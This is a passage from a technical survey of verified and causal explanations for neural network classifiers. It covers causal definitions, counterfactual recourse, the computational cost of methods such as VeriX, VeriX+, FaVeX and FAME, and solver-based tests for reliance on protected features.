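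Bertossi mainly aims to connect actual causes with the diagnosis of faulty systems, which is where the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations comes from. In one example, an "and" gate feeds an "or" gate whose other input is 1, but the output is 0. The only minimal diagnosis is that the "or" gate is broken. The assumption that the "or" gate works therefore has a responsibility of 1 for the contradiction between the circuit's design and its behaviour, and the same assumption about the "and" gate has a responsibility of 0. In general, a component is an actual cause if it belongs to a minimal diagnosis, and the rest of that diagnosis is its contingency. Engineers could use responsibility to decide which component to check first.

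Bertossi also applies this to classifiers, treating feature values as components, so the minimal diagnoses are again the contrastive explanations. However, the result about minimal diagnoses requires that assuming more faults never brings the contradiction back, which is not true of many classifiers. Consider a classifier with three binary features that outputs class 1 when x1 is 1 and x2 equals x3. For the instance (0, 0, 0), the only minimal diagnosis is {x1}. But if x1 and x3 are changed to 1, the class is still 0, and changing x2 to 1 as well produces class 1. Under the older kind of definition, "x2 = 0" is therefore an actual cause with a responsibility of 1/3, although x2 belongs to no minimal diagnosis and to no abductive or contrastive explanation. The modified definition does not count "x2 = 0" as a cause, which is more sensible here.

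### Causal explanations of images

Chockler and Halpern apply Halpern's definition of explanation to image classifiers. An explanation is relative to a set of contexts, which plays the same role as the perturbation region. The explanation's pixel values must be sufficient for the output in every context in the set. In each context where those values and the output both occur, some part of the explanation must also be part of an actual cause of the output. The explanation must also be minimal, and it must be true in at least one of the contexts.

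Strict sufficiency is hard to satisfy, so Chockler and Halpern also define partial explanations, which only have to meet the conditions with a certain probability. This creates a problem when the event is rare. If a classifier answers "no tumour" for nearly every brain scan, a single pixel can seem an excellent explanation of that answer. Chockler and Halpern suggest computing the probabilities only over patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring them to be very close to 1. The explanation would then include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. Explanations of digit classifications include background pixels for much the same reason.

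Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, built the tool ReX on a simpler causal model. Each pixel has a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a fixed masking value replaces it. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the image in its class when all the others are masked. Finding one exactly is intractable, so ReX approximates it:

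1. Split the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Mask each combination of rectangles and run the classifier, to see which rectangles help to preserve the class.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility score, then split the important ones again, down to fewer than 10 pixels.
4. Repeat this from 20 random starting splits and average the scores.
5. Starting from a fully masked image, reveal pixels in order of their score until the original class returns.

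Like LIME, ReX only runs the classifier, without inspecting its weights, so it can handle large networks. Chockler and colleagues compared it with other tools on three standard image networks. The table gives the average share of an ImageNet photograph that an explanation includes.

| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
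| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX took about 6 seconds per image. The comparison somewhat favours ReX, because the other tools only rank pixels, and Chockler and colleagues used ReX's last step to turn those rankings into explanations. Agreement with human outlines of the main object was more mixed. For ResNet50, 64% of ReX's explanation lay inside the outline on one dataset, against 32% for Grad-CAM, but on another dataset ReX had 62% and Grad-CAM 67%.

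The small size also reflects a much weaker claim. A solver's abductive explanation guarantees the class for all values of the free pixels, while ReX tests a single masking value. The running network shows how much depends on that value:

| Masking value | Smallest set that keeps (1, 0, 0) in class 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | the empty set |
| 0.6 | {x3} |
| 1 | {x2, x3} |

With a masking value of 0, even the fully masked input is in class 0, so the explanation needs no features. With a masking value of 0.6, showing x3 alone is enough to put the input in class 0, although (1, 1, 0) has the same x3 and is in class 1.

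ReX also has its own measure, sufficient responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains a given pixel. It differs from responsibility based on actual causes. For the abductive explanations of the running network, x2 and x3 score 1 when changes are limited to 0.3 and 1/2 when they are not, the reverse of the values above.

A claim based on one masking value can still be useful. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening looked for several explanations of a photograph that ResNet50 labels "racket" and found that part of the tennis player's shorts was enough for the label. The network's confidence in the label was higher for the shorts (0.25) than for two pieces of the image that included the racket (about 0.23 each).

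All these methods assume that pixels don't affect one another. Chockler and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that covering a cat's ear in a photograph doesn't change the pixels of its eye. The two may be correlated because real cats have both, but neither causes the other. Chockler and Halpern were less sure, and suggested that some images may contain causal connections between pixels that current methods ignore. The defence seems right for claims about the network, since anyone can edit one pixel of an image file without changing the others. It doesn't extend to changes in the photographed scene, where switching off a lamp changes thousands of pixels at once.

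### Spiking networks as causal models

A causal model can also include a network's internal units. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) does this for networks whose units either fire or do not fire at each time step. A unit adds up its inputs over time, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and then starts again from zero. Every unit gets one true-or-false variable per time step, with an equation that determines when it fires. The input units are exogenous and all the others are endogenous.

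Kar and colleagues computed abductive explanations with the deletion algorithm for networks that distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 9. They tried two encodings:

| Hidden units | SAT encoding | SMT encoding | Average explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.1 hours | 192 s | 98 pixels (12.5%) |
| 16 | 5.8 hours | 483 s | 214 pixels (27.3%) |
| 32 | 10.7 hours | 491 s | 164 pixels (20.9%) |

In pure logic, the equation for a threshold has to cover every set of inputs large enough to reach it, while SMT can compare a sum with the threshold directly. For networks that distinguish all ten digits, with weights of −1, 0 or 1, the SMT version took 16 minutes to an hour, and the explanations had 280 to 437 pixels.

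They also compared the results with SHAP. On average, 47% of the pixels that SHAP rated as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer, so they couldn't have affected the output. An abductive explanation never contains such a pixel, because the deletion algorithm can always drop a feature that the classifier ignores. This advantage comes from minimality rather than from the causal model. At least part of SHAP's error was due to sampling, since the error fell from 57% to 37% as the sample grew from 10,000 to a million.

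The causal model would matter more for questions about the hidden units, such as whether a unit's firing at one moment caused the later output. Kar and colleagues leave actual causes to future work.

### Why a counterfactual input may be bad advice

So far the causal claims have all been about the network. The argument against reading them as claims about the world has three premises:

1. A solver's query keeps some features exactly as they are and lets the others vary independently.
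2. In the world, features often affect one another, so an action that changes one feature also changes others.
3. A person who acts on a counterfactual input may therefore end up at a different input, and the network may put that one in a different class.

A counterfactual input therefore does not necessarily describe an effective action. The first premise is true of plain solver queries by design, and the second is hard to deny for features such as income and health.

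Beckers discusses a loan example by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera. A bank approves a loan if income plus five times savings is at least 225,000. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 scores 200,000, so the bank refuses. Whenever her income rises, her savings rise by 30% of the increase.

| Action | Income | Savings | Income + 5 × savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
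| raise income by 25,000, savings unchanged | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| raise income by 10,000, savings follow | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |
| raise income by 25,000, savings follow | 100,000 | 32,500 | 262,500 |

If only income may change, a solver returns an income of 100,000. This is correct for the bank's formula, and the applicant would get the loan at that income. But a smaller raise would be enough, because each extra unit of income adds 1 directly and another 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings. A raise of 10,000 therefore closes the gap of 25,000, and the raise in the solver's answer is two and a half times as large as necessary.

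In this example the advice works but takes a lot of effort. It can also fail completely. Suppose the better-paid job is in a more expensive city, so that her savings fall by 0.3 of the raise. At an income of 100,000 she has savings of 17,500 and a total of 187,500, so following the advice exactly has left her farther from approval than before.

Letting savings change with income also creates a problem, as Beckers points out. An applicant who hears that an income of 85,000 is enough may spend some of her savings, and then the bank refuses her again. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to name the variables that nobody may interfere with. Here the explanation would be that an income of 85,000 is enough if her original deposit stays at 2,500 and her savings continue to depend on her income as before. Holding savings fixed at 25,000 is different because it would itself be an intervention.

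The argument does not apply to some solver results. With savings of 45,000, the applicant gets the loan whatever her income is, so it doesn't matter how her income reacts to the change in savings. Beckers calls this direct sufficiency and proves that it implies the weaker kinds of sufficiency, in which other variables follow their equations. Abductive and conjunctive counterfactual explanations are directly sufficient with respect to their free features, but an action that changes one of their fixed features voids the guarantee.

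There is a further gap if the network only predicts the outcome, because changing the prediction may not change the outcome. In Beckers's version of the example, customers with savings above 1,000,000 take out a safety deposit box, so every applicant with a box has received a loan. A network trained on past decisions may learn that a box means approval. Taking out a box would then help an applicant get a loan if the bank lets the network decide, but not if loan officers make the decisions. In medicine, networks nearly always predict outcomes rather than decide them. A solver can prove which entry to change to lower the predicted risk of a heart attack, but changing that entry does not help the patient.

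### Adding the causal equations

One reply to the argument is to give the solver the missing equations. Instead of searching for a nearby input, it searches for a cheap action and computes the input that results. In the loan example, let a be the raise in income and b the amount the applicant saves on top of what follows from the raise:

- income = 75,000 + a
- savings = 25,000 + 0.3a + b

The bank's condition becomes 2.5a + 5b ≥ 25,000. A MILP solver can minimise the cost of a and b under this constraint and those that describe a network. Researchers call this recourse by intervention.

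The equations must specify which variable causes which, because ordinary feature constraints only rule out combinations of values. If we add "savings = 0.3 × income + 2,500" as a plain constraint and ask about savings of 30,000, the solver has to raise income to about 91,667, even though saving 5,000 by giving up holidays would not increase an applicant's income.

Strobel and colleagues compute all actual causes of a network's output when such equations connect its inputs. Their method covers true-or-false features and takes the equations as given. For each candidate cause, every other feature can either follow its equation or stay at its actual value. The algorithm leaves these choices open at first, computes bounds on the network's output, and splits into cases only where the bounds are inconclusive.

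In one example, a network predicts a high risk of default for an applicant with high income, high expenses and negative cashflow. High expenses are an actual cause of the prediction by themselves. Negative cashflow is an actual cause only under a contingency, which here means holding unsecured exposure at "no". Otherwise, removing the negative cashflow would leave this applicant with unsecured exposure, which keeps the predicted risk high. So even if the model's equations are right, advising the applicant to change an actual cause may not help, because the applicant may be unable to hold the contingency fixed.

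The equations greatly affect the results. On artificial test cases, treating the inputs as independent produced 59% more causes and recovered only a third of the true ones. Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that flags households in the US food-assistance programme for a review of possible benefit errors, using equations they derived from the programme's regulations. Ignoring the equations raised the median number of causes per household from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found that way were spurious. Even 23 causes are a lot for a caseworker to read. The method finished every artificial case with up to 28 variables within three minutes, but some larger ones timed out.

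"Spurious" here means spurious according to the equations, which are the weak point of this reply. Some of them are written in regulations, but nobody publishes the equation that connects a person's income and savings. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model and admits that such models are hard to obtain. Even a small error in an equation can change the result. If the applicant's savings rise by only 0.2 of any raise, an income of 85,000 brings her savings to 27,000 and the total to 220,000, and the bank refuses. A solver can guard against this error by requiring the action to work for every rate between 0.2 and 0.3, which means an income of 87,500, but it can't account for influences missing from the model.

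### Backtracking counterfactuals

A plain constraint is a bad basis for advice about savings, but it does express a backtracking counterfactual. An intervention changes a variable and leaves its causes alone, while a backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and states what must have been different earlier. An example is "If her savings had been 30,000, her income would have been higher, or she would have started with a larger deposit." With her income at 75,000, the deposit would have to be 7,500 instead of 2,500.

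In the safety deposit box example, "If she had a box, she would have got the loan" is true as a backtracking counterfactual, because only people with savings above 1,000,000 have a box. It is false as a claim about an intervention, because taking out a box would not increase her savings.

Backtracking suits people who want to know how a network treats realistic cases. The resulting input obeys all the equations, so it describes a person who could exist, whereas an intervention may produce someone with a deposit box and no money. But backtracking doesn't tell an applicant what to do, since she can't change her past. It needs the same causal equations as recourse by intervention, and a measure of how far the background conditions may depart from the actual ones. Someone has to judge whether a slightly higher income or a slightly larger deposit is the smaller departure, just as someone has to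 choose the distance for counterfactual inputs.

### Claiming only to explain the network

The other reply is to limit the explanation to claims about the network, not the world. A network's inputs can be set to any combination of values, so varying the features independently is the right way to find out why it produced a particular output. Beckers accepts this for what he calls model explanations, which are used to audit a model or build trust in it.

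He also proves that if no input affects another, it makes no difference whether the other features stay fixed or follow their equations, and several definitions of cause that philosophers have debated for decades coincide. Under that assumption, a feature value is a cause in Beckers's own sense exactly when it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. By the duality theorem, the same features occur in contrastive explanations, and so in the causes of the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. The definitions agree because explanations that make this assumption leave out the cases in which they differ.

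An audit limited to the network can therefore miss influences that start outside it. If a solver proves that changing only an applicant's sex never changes the decision, it rules out a direct effect, but sex may still affect the decision through occupation or working hours. Whether that indirect effect is unfair can't be determined from the network's weights.

Readers can also easily mistake the modest claim for a stronger one when an explanation is used in practice. An auditor can read "with an income of 100,000, the output would be approval" as a fact about a program, but an applicant who gets the same sentence in a letter from the bank will read it as an income to aim for.

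## What the computation costs and how far it scales

How much computation an explanation takes depends on how hard each solver query is and how many queries the method needs. Researchers have reduced both since 2022, but the networks they can explain are still small.

### How hard the problems are

Deciding whether a ReLU network's class can change within a region is NP-complete. A "satisfiable" answer is easy to check, and a fast method for all such queries would also solve every SAT problem quickly, because a network can compute any Boolean formula. If p and q are 0 or 1, ReLU(p + q − 1) computes "p and q", 1 − p computes "not p", and 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q) computes "p or q". A formula translates into a network with about one ReLU for each "and" or "or", and some 0/1 input makes the network output 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A few extra ReLUs can exclude inputs between 0 and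 1, since ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) equals 0.5 only at 0 and 1.

The other tasks build on this query:

| Task | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Test whether a set of features is sufficient | one query |
| Find a minimal abductive or contrastive explanation | one query per feature |
| Find a smallest contrastive explanation | one optimisation problem, also NP-hard |
| Find a minimum abductive explanation | possibly exponentially many queries |

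Only the last task is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Proving that a guessed set is sufficient still takes a hard query. A guessed contrastive set is easier to check, because a single input in another class proves that it works.

Finding the nearest counterfactual input is also hard, because deciding whether one exists within a given distance is the same NP-complete query. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case. Suppose a fast method always found a counterfactual input at most 1,000 times as far away as the nearest one. It would find one whenever one exists, so it would also answer the NP-complete query. Heuristics such as DASH avoid this difficulty by giving no guarantee.

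Finding semifactuals, which are inputs that differ from the instance but get the same decision, requires the same kind of search. "Even if your income had been 10,000 lower, you would have got the loan" is a semifactual statement. People usually want the semifactual farthest from the instance, because it shows how much could change without affecting the decision. For (1, 0, 0) in the running example, the farthest one by L1 distance is (0, 1, 0.5), where the score is exactly 0. To find it, a solver has to search for an input that is far from the instance but in the same class.

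These are worst cases, and typical queries can be quick. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) reports an average of 0.013 seconds per check on a digit classifier with 20 ReLUs, where each pixel could change by at most 3%. A whole explanation still took 161 seconds, because the method must test all 784 pixels and rule out nine other classes.

### Testing the least sensitive features first

The tool VeriX uses the deletion algorithm, but limits how much each feature can change. Features tested early are more likely to be dropped, so VeriX starts with those that seem to matter least. To estimate how much each pixel matters, it changes one pixel at a time, either setting it to 0 or inverting it (x becomes 1 − x), and measures the effect on the network's confidence.

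The kind of change matters. In the running example at (1, 0, 0), setting x2 or x3 to 0 has no effect because both are already 0. Reversing either one raises the score to 0.5, while reversing x1 leaves it at −0.5, so x1 should come first. VeriX uses reversal for handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black.

With a limit of 5% per pixel, explanations of digits averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random order. The gain was smaller for traffic signs with a limit of 0.5%, where explanations averaged 357 pixels with this order and 384 with a random order.

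VeriX also returns a counterfactual input for every feature it keeps. This requires no extra computation beyond saving the inputs, which the solver already finds during deletion. For one image of a 1, these inputs showed that some pixels were in the explanation to rule out an 8, and others to rule out a 5 or a 2. This makes a scattered set of background pixels easier to understand. However, the saved inputs are not the nearest counterfactuals, and each may also change any of the pixels that VeriX had already freed.

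Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, which took 13 seconds per digit to VeriX's 175 but returned 495 pixels. They tested each anchor by replacing the pixels outside it with parts of other images 1,000 times. The predicted class stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digit anchors and 15 of 100 traffic-sign anchors. They list VeriX as 100% robust, but its guarantee only covers changes of up to 5% or 0.5% per pixel, which is a much easier test than replacing the whole background.

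### Freeing features in batches

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, present VeriX+, which makes three main changes.

A form of binary search saves more time than any other change. Suppose the first 400 pixels in the order can all vary together without changing the class. Deletion needs 400 checks to establish this. VeriX+ splits the 784 pixels into two halves and frees the first 392 with one check. If a half fails, VeriX+ splits it again. The explanation is the same one deletion would give with that order, because a batch passes exactly when deletion would have freed all its pixels one by one. If nearly every pixel has to stay in the explanation, though, binary search can take up to twice as many checks as deletion.

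VeriX+ also tests the other classes in descending order of the network's confidence, because the runner-up is the most likely to replace the predicted class. Once it finds a class that can, it doesn't need to test the rest.

Finally, VeriX+ takes the perturbation limit into account when it orders the features. For each pixel, it lets only that pixel vary within the limit and computes a lower bound on the output for the predicted class. The pixels with the highest lower bounds come first, since varying them lowers that output the least.

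Here is what each change added for a convolutional network that classifies traffic signs, with a limit of 1% per pixel:

| Method | Pixels | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 569 | 1,898 |
| with the likeliest rival first | 569 | 1,313 |
| and binary search | 569 | 394 |
| and the order from bounds | 356 | 251 |
| the same, with QuickXplain instead of binary search | 355 | 330 |

QuickXplain is a 2004 algorithm for analysing contradictory constraints. If it can't free the first half of a batch, it tries the second half before splitting either, which in effect changes the order. This reduced the explanation from 569 to 506 pixels with the original order, but by less than one pixel with the better order, where it also took 79 seconds longer.

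This network is less demanding than one might expect of a convolutional network, because its convolutional layers have no ReLUs. It has only 20 ReLUs, all in one later layer. It distinguishes 10 of the dataset's 43 sign types with 90% accuracy.

For handwritten digits, the better order shortened the explanations by only about 5 pixels out of 106 on a similar network. Wu and colleagues suspect that those explanations were already close to the minimum size, but they didn't compute it.

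### Bounding the distance from the minimum

One can check such a guess against a lower bound on the size of the minimum explanation. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, compute such a bound from small contrastive explanations while a second process runs the deletion algorithm.

The lower bound starts with the number of necessary features, which are those that can each change the class alone. Next, the method looks for pairs of other features that can change the class together. By duality, every abductive explanation includes at least one feature from each pair, so the method adds the size of the smallest set that contains a feature from every pair, or a lower estimate of that size. This avoids listing all the contrastive explanations.

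In the running network with no distance limit, changing either x2 or x3 alone can change the class. The lower bound on explanation size is therefore 2, and since {x2, x3} is sufficient, it is a minimum explanation. With a limit of 0.3, changing the class requires changing both, so the lower bound is 1, which the explanation {x3} meets.

The two processes also share results. Deletion can skip any feature already known to be necessary, and if it frees one member of a pair, it must keep the other. Bassan and Katz add a faster way to find more features to keep. After the solver finds a counterexample, they hold the freed features at the counterexample's values and test the remaining features one by one. These queries are quick because nearly all the features are fixed.

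The tests used networks with hidden layers of 30 and 10 units and let free pixels take any value. They covered the 100 images in each dataset on which the network was least confident. After an hour, the ratio between the upper and lower bounds on the minimum explanation size averaged 1.61 for digits and 1.19 for images of clothing, so the clothing explanations were at most about 19% larger than the minimum on average. The true gap may be smaller, because the lower bound leaves out contrastive explanations with three or more features.

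Bassan and Katz also tried grouping neighbouring pixels into bundles and fixing or freeing each bundle as a whole. This left far fewer units to test, so every run finished within the hour. The explanations looked simpler but contained more pixels, since a bundle has to stay even if only one of its pixels is needed. Fixing all the pixels in the chosen bundles still guarantees the class.

### Explaining a smaller network first

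Another way to save time is to make each query easier. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) do this in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* by merging units that behave similarly within the perturbation region. Suppose one ReLU's output is always between 0 and 0.3 and another's is between 0.1 and 0.4. The simplest version replaces both with a single unit whose output can be anything from 0 to 0.4. The smaller network then allows every output of the original and some others, so any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

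If a set fails on the smaller network, the solver returns a counterexample, which the method runs through the original network. There are two possible outcomes:

- If the class really changes, the feature has to stay in the explanation.
- If it doesn't, the counterexample came from the merging. The method splits some of the merged units and tries again.

The method can usually decide most features with a network much smaller than the original, but in the worst case it ends up with the original. It reaches the same explanation as deletion and cuts the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds for small colour photographs, and from about 6.5 hours to under 3 hours for traffic signs.

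Merging also gives smaller explanations when the computation stops early. After 100 seconds, the average digit explanation had 204 pixels with merging and 409 without. Users can stop the computation at any point and still have a sufficient set.

Bassan and colleagues tested Anchors against the same perturbation limits as their own method, a fairer comparison than the one with VeriX. Anchors returned a sufficient set for 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the photographs. It took about a second or less per image, so the guarantee requires at least a hundred times as much computation.

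### Giving up exact answers

All these methods slow down sharply when the solver has to split many ReLUs into their two cases. An incomplete verifier avoids this by relying on bounds alone. The deletion algorithm treats the verifier's "unknown" results like timeouts, so the explanation is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

How much this matters depends on the perturbation limit. Wu and colleagues replaced VeriX's complete verifier with DeepPoly, which computes bounds without splitting:

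| Images | Limit | Complete verifier | Incomplete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits | 5% | 181 pixels, 175 s | 331 pixels, 106 s |
| traffic signs | 0.5% | 357 pixels, 854 s | 385 pixels, 858 s |

For digits, the explanation nearly doubled in size. For traffic signs, the limit was so small that the bounds were usually tight enough, but they saved no time either.

DeepPoly's advantage appears on large networks. VeriX used it to explain the predictions of a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLUs in about two and a half hours per image. The guarantee is as strong as for a small network, but it isn't known which features in the explanation are necessary.

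### Separating needed features from undecided ones

The largest network that De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) explain in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* has seven layers, 17.2 million parameters and about 230,000 ReLUs. They used a verifier that is complete in principle, but they stopped each query after 60 seconds. The average explanation of a digit had 452 pixels and took four hours. The verifier found no counterexamples in that time, so every pixel in the explanation was included because a query had timed out.

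They therefore propose a definition that sorts the features into three groups:

- invariant features, which the verifier has proved can vary
- counterfactual features, for which it has found an input in another class
- unknown features, for which it ran out of time

The unknown features stay in the explanation, but later queries also let them vary, which gives the verifier a larger region to search for counterexamples. On the same digit images, the explanation had 457 pixels, of which 207 were counterfactual and 249 unknown, and the time fell to 74 minutes.

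The split is useful, but it doesn't show that the counterfactual features are necessary. Suppose that, in the running network with a limit of 0.3, the verifier frees x1 and then times out on x2. Under the usual definition, x2 stays fixed, the verifier frees x3, and the explanation is {x2}. Under the new definition, x2 can vary while the verifier tests x3. The verifier finds (1, 0.3, 0.3) and labels x3 counterfactual, so the explanation becomes {x2, x3}, although x2 alone is sufficient.

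The tool FaVeX speeds up the search. It starts with binary search and switches to testing features one at a time after the first time a single feature fails. It reuses the ReLU splits from the previous query because consecutive queries differ little. When looking for a counterexample, it starts from the closest attempt in the previous query and varies only the new features.

On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, FaVeX took 30 seconds on average, compared with 477 for binary search alone. Most of the speedup came from the narrower search for counterexamples. The speedup was smaller on the largest network. For colour photographs, FaVeX was only about 5% faster than testing one pixel at a time, and binary search alone was slower than both, because so many pixels had to stay in the explanation. Reusing earlier splits gave no clear benefit on networks of this size.

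### Freeing many features with one bound

*FAME* shows that testing features separately and in parallel, which would remove the need for an order, works only for keeping features. If the class can change when a feature joins those already free, that feature has to stay, and a program can add any number of such features to the explanation at once. Freeing several features at once based on separate tests is unsafe. In the running network with a limit of 0.3, x2 and x3 can each vary safely alone, but together they can reach (1, 0.3, 0.3) and change the class.

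FAME therefore computes how much each feature could contribute to a change of class and adds the contributions up. It first bounds the network's output by a linear function of the inputs. In the running example, the ReLU's input lies between −0.3 and 0.3 within the limit, and the ReLU's output is at most half its input plus 0.15. This gives

s ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + x3 − 0.85.

At (1, 0, 0) the right-hand side is −0.35, so the features may raise it by up to 0.35 before class 1 becomes possible. Their largest contributions are:

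- x1: 0, because it is already at its maximum
- x2: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15
- x3: 0.3

FAME can free x1 and x2 together, since their total is 0.15, which leaves {x3} as the explanation. It can also free x1 and x3, whose total is 0.3, which leaves {x2}. It can't free x2 and x3 together, because their total is 0.45. An exact solver finds the same two explanations.

Choosing the largest batch is a knapsack problem: packing as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit. With two classes, taking the features in order of contribution, smallest first, solves it. With more classes, each feature has a separate weight for every rival class and each rival has its own limit, which makes the problem NP-hard. FAME uses a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the feature whose largest share of any limit is smallest. In one round, this rule came within about 9 pixels of the largest batch on average and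 was around ten times faster than solving the problem exactly.

The linear bound is looser when many features can vary. With a limit of 0.5 in the running example, the budget falls to 0.25 and the contribution of x3 rises to 0.5, so FAME can't free x3 with this bound. But if x2 is fixed at 0, the ReLU's input can't exceed 0, and a new bound for this smaller region, s ≤ x3 − 0.5, lets FAME free x3. FAME similarly tightens its bounds by limiting how many features may change at once. It computes new bounds after each batch and tests the remaining features individually at the end.

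The result is minimal only with respect to the bounds. To get a truly minimal explanation, FAME can pass the remaining features to VeriX+ with an exact solver:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, bounds only | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
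| signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

FAME's explanations were smaller on three of the four networks, even before the exact step. A set with unnecessary features can be smaller than a minimal one because a decision may have minimal explanations of very different sizes. On the fourth network, FAME's explanations were larger, which contradicts the paper's claim that they are consistently smaller. For the convolutional sign network, the exact step took more than two minutes and removed nothing on average, so its only benefit was proving that the explanations were minimal.

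*FAME* acknowledges that the gap between the bounds and the true output widens with depth, so explanations of deeper networks, such as its ResNet, are likely to include more unnecessary features.

### How large the explained networks are

The results below show how much the methods have progressed. Sizes and times are averages per image, and the limit is the largest change allowed to each pixel.

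| Method | Images | ReLUs | Limit | Pixels in explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion with MILP (2018) | two digits | 15 or 20 | none | about 500 of 784 | 53 s |
| VeriX | digits | 20 | 5% | 181 of 784 | 175 s |
| VeriX+ | signs | 20 | 1% | 356 of 1,024 | 251 s |
| FaVeX | signs | 100 | 10% | 287 of 1,024 | 30 s |
| FaVeX | digits | about 25,000 | 25% | 255 of 784 | 10 min |
| FaVeX | digits | about 230,000 | 25% | 457 of 784 | 74 min |
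| FaVeX | colour photographs | about 230,000 | 6% | 733 of 1,024 | 109 min |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the limits differ, and a smaller limit makes explanations smaller. The experiments also ran on different hardware, and the averages for the largest network come from only three images per dataset. Results for the same method can also differ between papers. For fully connected digit networks with a limit of 5%, VeriX+ explanations averaged 180 pixels in the method's own paper and 280 in the *FAME* experiments.

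The explanations in the last three rows also contain unknown features, so they are not known to be minimal. The explanation in the last row covers 72% of the image.

The two largest networks were trained with methods designed to make their robustness easier to prove, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to explain. Wu and colleagues found a related effect in a small digit network. Training on adversarial examples raised the share of correctly classified images with an empty explanation from 4% to 52%, and reduced the average size of the other explanations from 177 to 128 pixels.

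Current language models are far beyond this range. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the largest network in the table. Some newer models have more than a trillion.

Architecture is an obstacle as well as size. Language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different words. Attention multiplies values that all depend on the input, so the exact linear encoding used for ReLU networks doesn't apply. De Palma and colleagues test only ReLU networks without attention, and think that explaining other architectures at scale will require better verification techniques.

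Text also needs a different perturbation region, since changing a word by 5% has no obvious meaning. Wu and colleagues describe earlier work on classifiers that label text as positive or negative, which allowed each free word to be replaced by one of its closest neighbours in a numerical representation of meaning. The guarantee then covers only those substitutions and may exclude a rewording that any reader would consider equivalent.

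## Finding and repairing faults in a model

A developer who suspects a fault in a network usually has a specific question, such as whether it relies on an applicant's sex or a photograph's background. A solver can answer some of these questions with a proof, once someone has decided which behaviour counts as a fault.

### Does the model use a feature it should not?

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, give a test for reliance on protected features, such as sex or ethnicity, which should play no part in a decision. They define two kinds of bias:

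- A decision is biased if changing only protected features can change it.
- A classifier is biased if at least one of its possible decisions is biased.

One can prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its abductive explanations contains a protected feature. A classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has an abductive explanation that contains a protected feature.

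Their invented admissions classifier accepts applicants with good grades if they passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected features. All three applicants below have good grades.

| Applicant | Result | Abductive explanations | Biased decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: failed exam, male, rich hometown | admitted | {grades, sex}, {grades, hometown} | yes |
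| Lisa: passed exam, female, rich hometown | admitted | {grades, exam}, {grades, hometown} | no |
| Nancy: failed exam, female, other hometown | rejected | {exam, sex, hometown} | yes |

Bob's two explanations contain different protected features. He would keep his place if only his sex or only his hometown changed, but would lose it if both did. An auditor who changed one protected feature at a time would miss this.

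Lisa would get in whatever her sex and hometown, so the decision about her is unbiased. But her second explanation proves that the classifier is biased. Because the explanation is minimal, it no longer guarantees admission if we remove "rich hometown", so the classifier rejects some applicant with good grades. Nancy is such an applicant. If we give her a rich hometown, she matches Lisa's explanation and the classifier admits her. The two versions of Nancy differ only in a protected feature but get different decisions. The same argument works for any minimal explanation that contains a protected feature.

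A developer with access to the network can test a single decision or the whole classifier for bias without using explanations. For one decision, a single query fixes the unprotected features, frees the protected ones and checks whether the class can change. For the whole classifier, the solver can take two copies of the network with the same unprotected inputs and check whether they can disagree, which doubles the number of ReLUs. The theorem about classifiers is more useful to an outsider, who could prove bias from one explanation in a letter from a bank.

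A protected feature in an explanation proves that the network uses that feature only if the explanation is minimal. After a timeout, an explanation can still contain a protected feature that the network ignores. The explanations of the largest networks so far are not minimal. Constraints that exclude impossible inputs can also bring an ignored feature into an explanation.

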